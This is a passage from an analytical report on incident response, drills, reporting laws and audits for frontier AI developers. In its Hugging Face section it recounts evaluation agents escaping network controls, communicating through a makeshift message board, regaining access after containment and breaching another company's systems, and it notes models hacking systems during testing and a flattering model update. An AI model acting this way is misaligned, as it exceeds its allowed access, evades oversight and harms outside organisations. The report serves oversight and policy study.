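A response begins with detection, when a monitoring system or a person picks up a sign of trouble. In triage, staff work out what the sign means and how serious it is. Somebody then has to decide, for example, whether to shut down a service that customers are paying for. Containment means stopping the harm from spreading, for instance by revoking an intruder's access. Notification means telling regulators, police, customers and other victims. In recovery, the company restores its systems and makes sure the intruder cannot get back in.

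| Step | Tabletop exercise | Operational drill | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Usually skips it, because the facilitator announces the incident | Tests it if the defenders don't expect the drill | Time from the first hostile act to the first alert; share of planted signs that staff notice |
| Triage | Tests judgement on evidence that the facilitator supplies | Tests whether staff can find the evidence themselves | Time from alert to correct assessment; share of real alerts that staff dismiss |
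| Decision | Tests who has authority and what they would choose | Adds time pressure and absent managers | Time from assessment to decision; whether the person had the authority |
| Containment | Can reveal that no plan exists | Tests whether the plan works | Time from the order to the intruder's last successful access; accounts that staff missed |
| Notification | Tests whether staff know their duties and can draft a report | Tests whether the contacts answer | Time from the start of the legal clock to the report; errors and omissions |
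| Recovery | Can reveal that no plan exists | Tests whether the systems come back clean | Time to restore service; whether the same attack works again |

If the hypothetical developer's head of security and head of research each believe that the other must approve a shutdown, an hour's tabletop discussion will reveal the misunderstanding with no risk to customers. But the managers may also agree in that discussion to revoke the contractor's access, and nobody will learn that the contractor has a second account until an engineer tries to revoke it.

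To test detection, a company needs to surprise its defenders. It can run a simulated attack like those in the previous section, or plant harmless signs of an intrusion, such as a login from an unusual place, and count how many its staff notice. Without such tests, a company may not know how much it depends on luck. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) recounts that Anthropic learned an internal deployment of its Mythos model had gained unauthorised access from an email the model sent to one of its researchers, who was having lunch in a park.

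A drill also has to cover the systems where an incident is likely to start. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company carefully monitors agents on its Codex platform but runs models under evaluation on a separate system that it does not monitor by default. Even a very successful drill on Codex might not have shown how quickly OpenAI would notice a problem in an evaluation.

#### Comparing the response with the speed of the harm

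The times from a drill are hard to judge until someone compares them with the time an attacker needs. Suppose the invented developer's weights fill one terabyte and a thief can copy them at 100 megabits per second. The copying takes about 22 hours, and once it is complete the company has no way to recall the copy. To interrupt the theft, the company needs

time to detect + time to triage + time to decide + time to contain < 22 hours.

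If a drill gives nine, four, three and one hours for these steps, the company cuts off the thief after 17 hours, with nearly a quarter of the file still to copy. If the drill takes place on a Saturday and the only manager who may disconnect the server doesn't answer the phone for seven hours, the decision takes ten hours instead of three. The total rises to 24 hours, and the thief copies the whole file even though the engineers worked just as fast.

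The same calculation can help the developer choose a fix. The developer could appoint a deputy, which would save up to seven hours on a weekend, or limit data leaving the server to 10 megabits per second. At that rate, the copying would take more than nine days, so a 24-hour response would leave ample time.

One successful drill is weak evidence that the next response will succeed. If drills are independent trials, the calculation behind the rule of three shows that one success in one attempt rules out only failure rates above 95 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Ten successes in ten attempts rule out only rates above 26 per cent, and few companies will want to shut down a real service ten times a year. Planted alerts cost much less to run. If staff handled 60 of them correctly in a row, the company could conclude with the same confidence that the failure rate for similar alerts is below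 about 5 per cent. A company can therefore measure the reliability of its detection and triage much more precisely than the reliability of a full shutdown.

### Reporting deadlines and when the clock starts

AI rules set clearer time limits for notification than for any other step. These rules now include the Illinois bill described earlier, which Governor J. B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The laws of California and New York and the EU's Code of Practice also set deadlines for the first report.

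| Rule | First report due | The clock starts when the developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | becomes aware that its model was involved |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | discovers the incident, or the imminent risk |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | determines that an incident has occurred, as the governor's announcement of the law put it |
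| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred |

The Code's shortest reporting limit is two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, the developer must then send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

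The starting points give a company different amounts of control over the deadline. If the clock starts when the developer *determines* that an incident has occurred, a slow investigation postpones the deadline. The Illinois wording is stricter because the clock can start before the company reaches a conclusion. If its engineers already have logs that would convince a reasonable person that an incident occurred, the company can't gain time by delaying its final assessment. But none of these clocks starts before the company notices something.

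#### A report that is on time and a month late

The following timeline shows how large the gap can be under the Illinois rule, which treats theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury.

| Date | What happens | Days since the theft |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | A thief copies the invented developer's weights | 0 |
| 6 March | Monitoring software flags the transfer; an analyst takes it for a backup and closes the alert | 4 |
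| 23 March | Criminals use the stolen model to attack a hospital, and patients come to harm | 21 |
| 1 April | The hospital's investigators send the developer traces of the attack | 30 |
| 2 April, 10:00 | The developer matches the traces to its own model, and the 72-hour clock starts | 31 |
| 4 April, 16:00 | The developer reports the incident to the state | 33 |

The developer reports after 54 hours, 18 hours before the deadline, but 33 days after the theft and 29 days after its own software flagged the transfer. The analyst's mistake probably doesn't breach the reporting duty, because on 6 March nobody had been hurt and there was no critical safety incident to report. If harm is still imminent on 2 April, a separate duty requires the developer to tell the police or another public safety authority within 24 hours.

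A company that detects an incident late can still score perfectly in a drill that measures only how quickly it reports. The record should therefore contain at least three times: when the hostile act began, when staff first had facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, and when the report went out. The interval between the first and second times measures detection and triage, and the law limits only the interval between the second and third.

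Drills can also test whether staff can write the required incident report. According to Morrison Foerster, an Illinois report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. An observer can give a team realistic logs, time the drafting, and check the draft against this list. The state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the reporting rules and up to $3 million for later ones, so a developer has a financial reason to find out beforehand whether its staff can meet them.

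Some in the industry worry that short deadlines produce bad reports. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, warns against timelines that implicitly assume the developer has already found the root cause (*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, 2026). This is a sensible objection to demanding a full explanation in three days, but it hardly applies to the Illinois rule, which requires only a short statement. The EU Code deals with the problem by spreading the information over several reports.

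### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 an incident caused by OpenAI's own models tested the company's response much harder than a planned exercise would have. OpenAI was evaluating how well the models could hack, with some safeguards switched off but with controls meant to keep them off the internet. The models were working as agents, which act over many steps without a person directing each one. They got around the controls and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently looking for material that would help them with the evaluation.

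Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report. The date Hugging Face cut off access comes from Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Step |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a makeshift message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Detection |
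| 27 June | A monitoring alert leads responders to a cybersecurity evaluation; on-call staff advise that it need not stop | Detection, triage, decision |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident and takes the compromised service offline | Containment |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations | Recovery |
| 8 July | Agents regain access to the internet | |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems; Hugging Face cuts off access on the 13th | Containment, by Hugging Face |
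| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | Notification, by Hugging Face |
| 19 July | A security alert prompts OpenAI to investigate and to begin stopping evaluation runs | Detection, containment |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity with the breach and tells Hugging Face | Triage, notification |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement to the public | Notification |

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and told the public a day later, so it would have easily met a 72-hour limit that started on 20 July. By then, nine days had passed since its agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, and about eight weeks had passed since one of its teams saw the early signs.

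In June, the alert went off and responders correctly traced the activity to an evaluation, so detection in the narrow sense was not the main problem. They then judged that the evaluation could continue. The observation from late May might have changed that judgement, but OpenAI says that leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' communications even when they handled the incident of 5 July. A tabletop exercise could have tested this with little effort. The facilitator would have described the June alert to the on-call staff, asked whether they would stop the run, and asked who else in the company might know something relevant.

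On 5 July, the day it opened the incident, OpenAI took the compromised service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July the agents had found another way out. The initial response would have looked good in a drill that ended when the attackers lost access. To catch this kind of failure, observers should also let the attackers try again after the company declares its systems safe.

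Hugging Face shut the agents out two days after they entered its production systems and six days before the alert that led OpenAI to the breach. Booth reports that Hugging Face had also gone to the police before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack on 16 July but did not make the connection until 20 July. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI had asked for help revoking some Hugging Face credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them. A developer can learn from this to include outsiders in its drills. For example, an observer might pose as a victim, write to the company's public security address, and time how long the message takes to reach someone who can stop an evaluation.

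The agents also got into OpenAI's own systems. There they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In many drills, defenders can assume that their tools still work and that nobody is reading their messages. At least some drills should make staff respond without their usual monitoring software or chat system.

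#### What the record can prove

A real incident tests all six steps without a facilitator or an agreed end. Its record is therefore better evidence of a company's response than a drill, at least for incidents of the same kind. An auditor should still ask who wrote the record. OpenAI commissioned the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to analyse the episode, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the June alert, the response of 5 July and the alert of 19 July. The choice is reasonable for a study of how the agents behaved, but it means that readers depend mainly on OpenAI's own account of how the company responded. OpenAI also engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

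OpenAI's account is more credible because it includes several admissions against the company's interest. OpenAI writes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and that it is still reviewing how it handles incidents in training and evaluation.

Other developers have had similar incidents but have published less about the timing. Axios notes that Anthropic and Meta have both reported that their models hacked real systems during testing before release. The Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Anthropic disclosed this on 30 July. If the first breach took place in April, the public learned of it at least three months later. Without knowing when Anthropic first noticed the breach, readers can't tell how much of that time went to detection, investigation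 or notification.

#### Would the law have required a report?

Booth writes that no law required OpenAI to disclose the breach. He says the California and New York laws cover only incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a think tank, told him that the threshold is so high that companies would report only the most serious incidents. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law, has written that the version the legislature passed would have required disclosure, and that the governor signed a weaker one after lobbying.

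The Illinois law might not have required a report either, had it been in force. Nobody is known to have been hurt. The part of the definition that fits most closely covers a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls. OpenAI's agents got round controls, but it is debatable whether they did so by deception. The deception must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. The law's exclusion for evaluations designed to elicit deception might not have exempted the company, because this evaluation was designed to measure hacking skill.

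The Frontier Model Forum would leave near misses and early warnings to voluntary channels, arguing that broad reporting duties would overwhelm officials with trivial reports and discourage companies from sharing information. The Forum's members are among the companies that would have to report, so they have an interest in narrow definitions. Their concern about volume is fair, but a breach of another company's production systems is hardly trivial, and a threshold low enough to include it would still exclude most anomalies. Cases below the present thresholds may also be the most useful to a regulator judging incident response, because they are common enough to measure and they test the same steps as a disaster would.

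### What is public about AI response exercises

Evidence from an exercise can show that people took part, what went wrong, and whether anybody fixed it. Little of the public material about AI shows more than that people took part.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran two tabletop exercises on AI security incidents in 2024 with companies, federal agencies and international partners. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the main aims were to improve how industry and government share information and to examine how companies respond to an AI incident with several stages. CISA planned to use the lessons in a playbook for cooperation, and the second exercise tested a draft of it with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. This is some evidence of repair, since the agency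 revised a shared procedure and tested it, but it is not evidence about any single developer. A company could truthfully tell an auditor that it took part, and the auditor would still not know how well its staff performed or whether they did much at all.

The fullest findings come from exercises that tested governments. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model with government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second round, an equally capable rival model with few safeguards became available for anyone to download. The officials then lost the leverage they had held over a single developer.

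The officials had no agreed thresholds for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also could not reliably assess the model themselves and depended on what its developer chose to tell them. International negotiations moved too slowly to help. The priorities they identified included escalation thresholds agreed in advance, independent technical expertise, and structured channels for information from developers.

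The first finding is also relevant to developers, because OpenAI's on-call staff faced a small version of the same problem on 27 June. A written rule might have settled it, such as one requiring staff to stop the evaluation after any unexplained contact between supposedly isolated agents until a named manager restarts it. Officials in the exercises lacked such thresholds, and the exercises don't show whether any of the three governments has since adopted them.

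Two other public documents from 2026 describe good practice but report no exercises. The Frontier Model Forum's brief separates three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is continuous and mostly voluntary, incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority, and incident response is containing the harm and recovering from it. The Forum warns that a duty to report incidents does not make an organization able to respond to them. Slides for a workshop two days later, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), make the same distinctions. Citing either document would show only that a developer knows what good preparation looks like.

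In October 2026 an OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company "conducts preparedness exercises where teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*. The word "discuss" suggests tabletop exercises, although "work through" could include more. The statement gives no dates, participants or results. According to NDTV's account of the same Axios report, AI companies' scenarios include a swarm of agents escaping from an internal test, which would at least cover the events of July. But the planning it describes is largely about how the public and politicians would react to a catastrophe. Practice at briefing Congress is useful to a company, but it doesn't show that its engineers can stop the agents.

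The Future of Life Institute's survey, whose most recent entries date from October 2025, contains more specific claims. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, stated that it had held at least one full live emergency drill in the previous twelve months. It also said it had successfully tested returning to an earlier version of its model and could do so worldwide within 12 hours. Those are the right things to test, and an auditor could check the 12-hour figure. However, the answers are self-reported, and Z.ai did not say what went wrong in the drill.

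OpenAI said in the same survey that it could also return to an earlier model worldwide, and that it had done so after an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. This is better evidence than a test because the company used the mechanism on a live product. However, the evidence concerns faulty updates to products that customers use, and does not show how quickly OpenAI would stop an internal evaluation.

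| Exercise or document | Participation | Findings | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA, 2024 | Yes, by type of organisation | Used for a shared playbook; none by company | Draft playbook tested in the second exercise; none by company |
| Shamir and colleagues, 2026 | Yes, 15 to 20 officials in each of three countries | Yes, about governments | Priorities only |
| Frontier Model Forum brief and NIST workshop, 2026 | No exercise | None | None |
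| OpenAI's statement, 2026 | Claimed, without dates | None | None |
| Z.ai's survey answers | Claimed, at least one live drill in twelve months | None | None |

#### Do exercises improve the real response?

The Frontier Model Forum writes that organisations with response playbooks, tested escalation procedures and existing outside contacts are better placed to respond than those that build them under pressure. This is very plausible, but the Forum's brief cites no study to support it. A convincing study would be difficult because serious incidents are rare. The companies that rehearse most may also have the largest security teams, so a faster response could be due to staffing rather than rehearsal.

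A developer could get some evidence of whether drills help by comparing the steps it drills with those it doesn't. Suppose the invented company drills the revocation of accounts every month but has never practised notifying customers. If, over several real incidents, revocation becomes much faster and notification doesn't, the drills are a likely reason, since both steps rely on the same staff and budget. The comparison is imperfect, because the company may have chosen to drill the step that was easiest to improve. But it would need only the times that the company should record for each drill and incident anyway.

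### Emergency exercises at nuclear plants

American nuclear regulators have been dealing with these questions since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. While the mock attacks in the previous section test whether guards can keep intruders out, emergency exercises test the response after something has gone wrong, including whether the plant and the surrounding authorities could warn or evacuate the public.

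Under rules from 1980, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may license a reactor only if it finds "reasonable assurance that adequate protective measures can and will be taken" in an emergency. Plants must hold a major exercise every two years, with smaller drills in between. The NRC evaluates the plant's performance, and FEMA evaluates the state and local response. The rules also require plants to correct deficiencies found in the exercises.

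"Reasonable assurance" is a prediction about a future emergency, so an exercise can support it but not prove it. The phrase "can and will" covers both ability and action. A plan with enough buses for an evacuation may show that the authorities can move people. Whether they will do so depends on drivers turning up and officials giving the order, and an exercise is one of the few ways to get evidence about that before an accident.

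The NRC also limits the time before notification, which the AI rules mostly don't. A plant must be able to assess and declare an emergency within 15 minutes after its operators have indications that conditions have crossed a set threshold. It must also be able to notify state and local authorities within 15 minutes of the declaration. Operators who declare an emergency late therefore fail the first requirement, even if they notify the authorities immediately afterward. An AI rule could copy this by giving developers a fixed time to assess certain alerts, such as a large transfer from a server that holds weights. The closed alert of 6 March in the invented theft could then have been a breach in itself. The rule would need a carefully chosen list of alerts, because an AI company's monitoring produces far more false alarms than a reactor's pressure gauge.

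#### When does a failed exercise count against the plan?

In the early 1980s the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tried to keep the results of emergency exercises out of its licensing hearings. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, sued, and a federal appeals court ruled against the NRC in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1984). The court reasoned that because the NRC relied on exercises in deciding whether to license a plant, the law entitled the plant's opponents to a hearing on their results.

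The decision did not settle how bad an exercise result had to be before opponents could contest a licence over it. Something goes wrong in every large exercise, so they could have raised even minor errors, such as a late telephone call. The NRC addressed this in the case of Shoreham, a plant on Long Island. The state and county governments opposed the plant's emergency plan and refused to take part in its exercise of February 1986, so the utility's own staff had to take their place. The Commission ruled that the hearing should consider only "fundamental flaws" in the plan. An NRC appeal board later held that a flaw was fundamental only if the exercise revealed a failure in an essential part of the plan and correcting it required a significant revision of the plan. A licensing board found in 1988 that the Shoreham exercise had revealed flaws of this kind.

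A bus driver who takes a wrong turn during an exercise has made a mistake that more training can probably correct. But if every driver gets stuck because the plan assigns nobody to clear blocked roads, the plan is defective, and better drivers won't fix it. Because of this distinction, a company doesn't lose its licence over bad luck during an exercise, and it can't dismiss a defective plan as bad luck.

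The same test could help an auditor who reads an AI developer's drill report. Suppose an engineer at the invented developer revokes the wrong contractor's account and loses twenty minutes. Containment is essential, but a clearer screen or some practice would correct the error, so it does not meet the second condition. The failure to reach the manager does meet it if the plan gives only that manager the authority to disconnect the server, because the response will then fail whenever the manager is unavailable, and only a change to the plan will fix that.

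OpenAI's decision of 27 June is harder to classify. If a clear rule required the on-call staff to stop the evaluation and they overlooked it, the failure was a mistake. If no such rule existed, or if there was no way for what one team saw in May to reach the people handling incidents in July, an essential part of the plan was missing. OpenAI's plan of action includes centralising its incident response process, which suggests that the company did not attribute the failure to individual error alone.

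AI developers face no equivalent of the Shoreham hearing, where opponents could dispute how failures were classified. A company that grades its own drill will be tempted to call every failure a mistake. In Illinois, the independent auditor could challenge that label if the developer has promised a working response in its framework. The auditor would need the drill's logs and the plan staff were following at the time, as well as the company's own summary.

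## What happens to the findings

How much repair work follows a failure in a drill depends partly on whether the developer classes it as a mistake or a defect. The developer makes similar decisions about everything its red teams find, and a serious finding can disappear in the process even if nobody lies. An example is the help-desk finding from the invented developer's first simulated theft, in which the testers used a telephone call to get a contractor's account and access to the weights.

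### From discovery to closure

Suppose the testers hand over a draft report on 4 May. It gives the time of the call, the name of the account and the logs that show the marker file leaving the network, so the company can confirm what happened. A security manager then rates the finding's severity, which determines the deadline for repairing it. Gekker and colleagues want red-teaming specifications to include such deadlines, for example two weeks for urgent weaknesses and four weeks for high-priority ones. Under those limits, the company would have until 18 May to repair the weakness if the manager rates it urgent, or until 1 June if it is high priority.

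The finding also needs an owner, a named person who is accountable if the repair misses its deadline. Here the help desk reset the password, but the infrastructure team had given a contractor access to the weights. If the help-desk supervisor owns the repair, the server will probably stay as it was, so the owner should be someone with authority over both teams.

Once the owner reports a repair, a tester who did not work on it tries the attack again. The company closes the finding if the attack fails and reopens the repair if it succeeds.

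#### Where a finding can disappear

Lowering a finding's severity rating is the easiest way to obscure it, since only one word has to change. Suppose a company has ten urgent findings and repairs six within the two-week deadline and the other four in 25 days, so it meets 60 per cent of its deadlines. If it re-rates the four late ones as high priority, which allows more time, it has met all of them, although it repaired nothing sooner. Some downgrades are right, because testers can overrate what they find. An auditor can judge them more easily if the record keeps the testers' original rating, names the person who changed it and gives the reason.

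A company may also accept a risk, meaning that a manager decides to leave the weakness unfixed. This can be sensible. For example, requiring the help desk to call back every caller before resetting a password might lock out an engineer during an outage. But an accepted finding leaves the list of open work, and nobody has to look at it again. An acceptance is more credible if it names a manager with the authority to make it, describes what the company will do in the meantime, and expires on a set date.

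Some repairs fix only the reported instance. If the invented developer disabled only the one contractor's account, forty other contractors might still be able to read the server. Similarly, a repair to a model might block the exact wording of a jailbreak but leave every paraphrase working. Gekker and colleagues want specifications to define when a finding requires a change of architecture as well as a patch. In this example, the developer might need to move the weights to a system that no contractor's account can reach, which would probably take longer than two weeks. It could meet the deadline with a temporary measure, but it should keep the finding open until it finishes the larger change.

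A company that closes a finding without a retest relies on the word of whoever made the repair, and a small retest may not add much evidence. Suppose the help desk has had new training, but a persuasive caller still gets a reset one time in four. A single retest call has a 75 per cent chance of being refused, and if it is, the company would close the finding. If the testers make ten independent calls to different employees, the chance that all ten are refused is about 6 per cent (0.75¹⁰). Ten calls take perhaps an afternoon, so a company has little excuse for stopping at one.

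Gekker and colleagues accept that enforcing a specification's deadlines would depend on company policy or regulation. The invented developer could make its two-week deadline legally binding by writing it into a framework that state law requires it to follow.

### What an auditor can conclude

When the developer ran the exercise itself, an auditor has only the records and the people who were there. Records are good evidence of security failures, since a company has little reason to invent a successful theft of its own model weights. They are weaker evidence of success, because a report of no failures doesn't show whether the company stopped the testers early or omitted some of their findings. The auditor can reduce this doubt by comparing the final report with a draft obtained directly from the testers.

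An auditor that observed the exercise can confirm that the testers made the calls, worked the stated hours and reported what they found. But the company still chose the scope and the testers, and staff who know an auditor is watching may be more careful than usual.

An auditor that commissions the exercise sets the scope and picks the testers. It can ask for ten calls instead of one, or have the testers try the accounts that the company said it had removed from the server. The auditor also sees the report first, so the company can't soften it beforehand. A clean result still depends on the testers' skill and time, so the auditor has to be ready to defend its own estimate of the detection rate.

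#### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to measure an auditor's confidence in a conclusion, whether good or bad for the company. An auditor could therefore report with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Time and access | What an audit can detect | What it can miss |
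|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; several versions of a model through its programming interface, some internal documents, key staff | Basic failures of safeguards; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company conceals |
| AAL-2 | At least months; deeper access to important systems, records of decisions and past incidents, staff from several departments | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment |
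| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections, logs that reveal tampering | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen |

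In an AAL-1 audit, the auditor can do some red-teaming but concentrates on one AI system, largely accepts the company's statements, and might never examine the help desk. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, repeats a sample of the company's evaluations, and reads the logs of how staff escalated problems. AAL-2 seems to be the lowest level at which an auditor could responsibly say that a company fixes the problems its testers find.

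An auditor will usually check only a sample of the closed findings. Suppose a developer has closed 200 findings, 20 of them without a real repair. An auditor who picks 20 at random and traces each one to its retest has about an 11 per cent chance of missing all the bad closures. The auditor should draw the sample from the testers' original reports, because a list of closed findings leaves out any that the developer never entered.

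Brundage and colleagues also ask for more independence at each higher level. At AAL-1, auditors disclose conflicts of interest in the usual way. AAL-2 adds cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and requires auditors to have several sources of income. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay the auditors.

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It estimates that an AAL-1 audit costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, "with very high uncertainty". The Illinois audit duty begins at $500 million in revenue, and $1 million is only 0.2 per cent of that, so cost is not a strong objection to AAL-2. In January 2026 the paper judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. Several of its contributors work for organisations that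 evaluate or audit AI, so they have an interest in more auditing, though the paper openly acknowledges how much the cheaper levels miss.

Brundage and colleagues expect that companies will be able to repair problems before an auditor publishes its results. Early repairs are good for security, but readers of a clean report may not learn that the company had a serious weakness a month earlier. If the auditor reports both the weakness and the repair, readers can also see how the company responds to problems.

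A closed finding can become a problem again when the system changes. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift, and their examples include a relaxed filter and a new tool that the model can use. A company may also fix its main product but forget a version it adapted for one customer. The paper therefore recommends that each conclusion state the conditions it depends on, and lapse when those conditions no longer hold. For example, the help-desk finding might stay closed only while the company keeps the same ring-back procedure and runs its own help desk.

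### How a finding weakens a safety case

A severity rating tells engineers how quickly to act, but not which of the company's claims about safety has become doubtful. A safety case can show this. It is a structured argument that a system is safe enough, in which a general claim rests on narrower claims and each of those rests on evidence. Suppose the invented developer argues that releasing its model will not materially help anyone to start an epidemic, and supports this with three narrower claims:

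- The safeguards stop people without biological training from getting usable instructions.
- No outside group up to the strength of a criminal syndicate can reach the weights.
- The company notices and blocks users who keep trying to defeat the safeguards.

The simulated theft contradicts the claim about the weights. It also weakens the other two's support for the general claim, because a thief with the weights could remove the safeguards and run the model where the company cannot monitor it.

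The finding is harder to lose once it is part of this argument. If the company fixes the problem, the retest becomes new evidence for the claim about the weights. If it accepts the risk, it has to narrow that claim, perhaps to cover only lone hackers, and then check whether the general claim still follows. If it leaves the safety case unchanged, it is making a claim that its own records contradict.

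*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a reporting rule. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case" arguing that the model poses no unacceptable risk of, for example, a large cyberattack. Any event that weakens a claim in that document would count as an incident, which the developer would have to report to a government agency immediately, and at most 24 hours after discovering it. The agency could then investigate the cause and require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

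The paper's example includes the claim that a model cannot help a technically skilled person who isn't a security expert find and exploit software flaws in realistic conditions. If a red team showed after release that it could, the definition would seem to count this as an incident, even though nobody had been hurt. Ortega defends the low threshold by comparing AI with nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous pathogens, where reporting rules also cover near misses. The Illinois law sets a much higher threshold.

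Taken literally, the definition might cover too much, since most findings weaken some claim slightly and an agency has little use for a daily list of minor jailbreaks. Requiring a minimum effect on the claim would help. The definition would also give developers a reason to write vague claims, as the state framework laws do. Ortega's proposal covers models already released to the public, though he notes that it could in principle extend to internal use. As it stands, it would probably not have covered OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, which began in an internal evaluation.

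### The written finding in court

A written finding helps engineers repair a weakness, but it also shows that the company knew about it. Suppose criminals steal the invented developer's weights in August by deceiving the help desk, and someone harmed by the stolen model sues in an American court. The report of 4 May would show that the company had known for three months that its help desk was vulnerable. If the record shows a repair on 15 May and ten test calls on 20 May that failed to deceive the help desk, the company can argue that it took reasonable care. If the record shows nothing after 4 May, the company would have been better off in court without the report.

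#### Legal privilege

Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke explain in *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems* how American companies can try to keep red-team reports from their opponents. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, and most courts ask whether that was their main purpose. If a lawyer orders a test to find out whether a hiring system discriminates illegally, the results have a good chance of protection. A routine test is not protected merely because a lawyer was involved. The results of the simulated theft might well not qualify, because the company would want to know whether its weights were safe even if no law required it to protect them.

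The three lawyers recommend separate tests for legal and business purposes, with different testers. They base this on a lawsuit over a data breach at the retailer Target, which had run one investigation for business reasons and another under outside lawyers. The court held that the lawyers' investigation was privileged. The three wrote while President Biden's AI order was still in force, when no court had ruled directly on AI red-teaming, and they do not guarantee that their approach will work.

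Legal privilege can leave regulators and auditors with very little information about the findings. Showing a report to a regulator can waive the privilege, sometimes for related documents too. Eichen and colleagues therefore think it safest to disclose nothing from these tests to regulators or the public, or to keep any disclosure minimal and general. A developer that followed this advice might tell the EU's AI Office little more than that it had red-teamed the model. Sending the office the full report might waive the privilege in an American court.

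Secrecy can also make it harder to fix the problems an exercise finds. Eichen and colleagues advise giving the report to as few employees as possible, generally those who deal with the legal risks. If lawyers restrict who may read a finding, more companies may miss the significance of early signs, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face breach.

Keeping business tests separate from legally privileged ones could help an auditor if the business tests are thorough, because the company has less reason to withhold those reports. It would do harm if the company ran the thorough tests through its lawyers and showed the auditor only the mild ones. An auditor should therefore ask whether any privileged tests exist and what they covered, even if it cannot read the results.

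Privilege protects the communication but not the underlying facts. Opposing lawyers can ask an employee under oath whether anyone gained access to the model weights, even if the employee knows the answer only from a privileged report. An auditor could similarly ask for the date, system, repair and retest of each finding without asking for the legal analysis. Disclosing these details carries some risk for the company, since courts are more likely to find that it waived privilege when a disclosure includes specific facts on which the lawyers relied. If the company refuses, the auditor should say in its opinion that it could not examine the findings.

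#### Product liability in the EU

European law gives a developer less reason to avoid learning about defects. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone harmed by a defective product must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless or knew of the defect.

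A manufacturer can escape liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Choosing not to test therefore does not help it use this defence. A red-team finding of the defect before release would make the defence very hard to use. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

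The directive lets individuals claim compensation for death, injury, and damage to property or data. It is therefore more relevant to a chatbot that gives a patient dangerous medical advice than to a theft of model weights, where the chain of causation from the defect to the victim's harm is longer and harder to prove.

### Do legal defences reward discovery?

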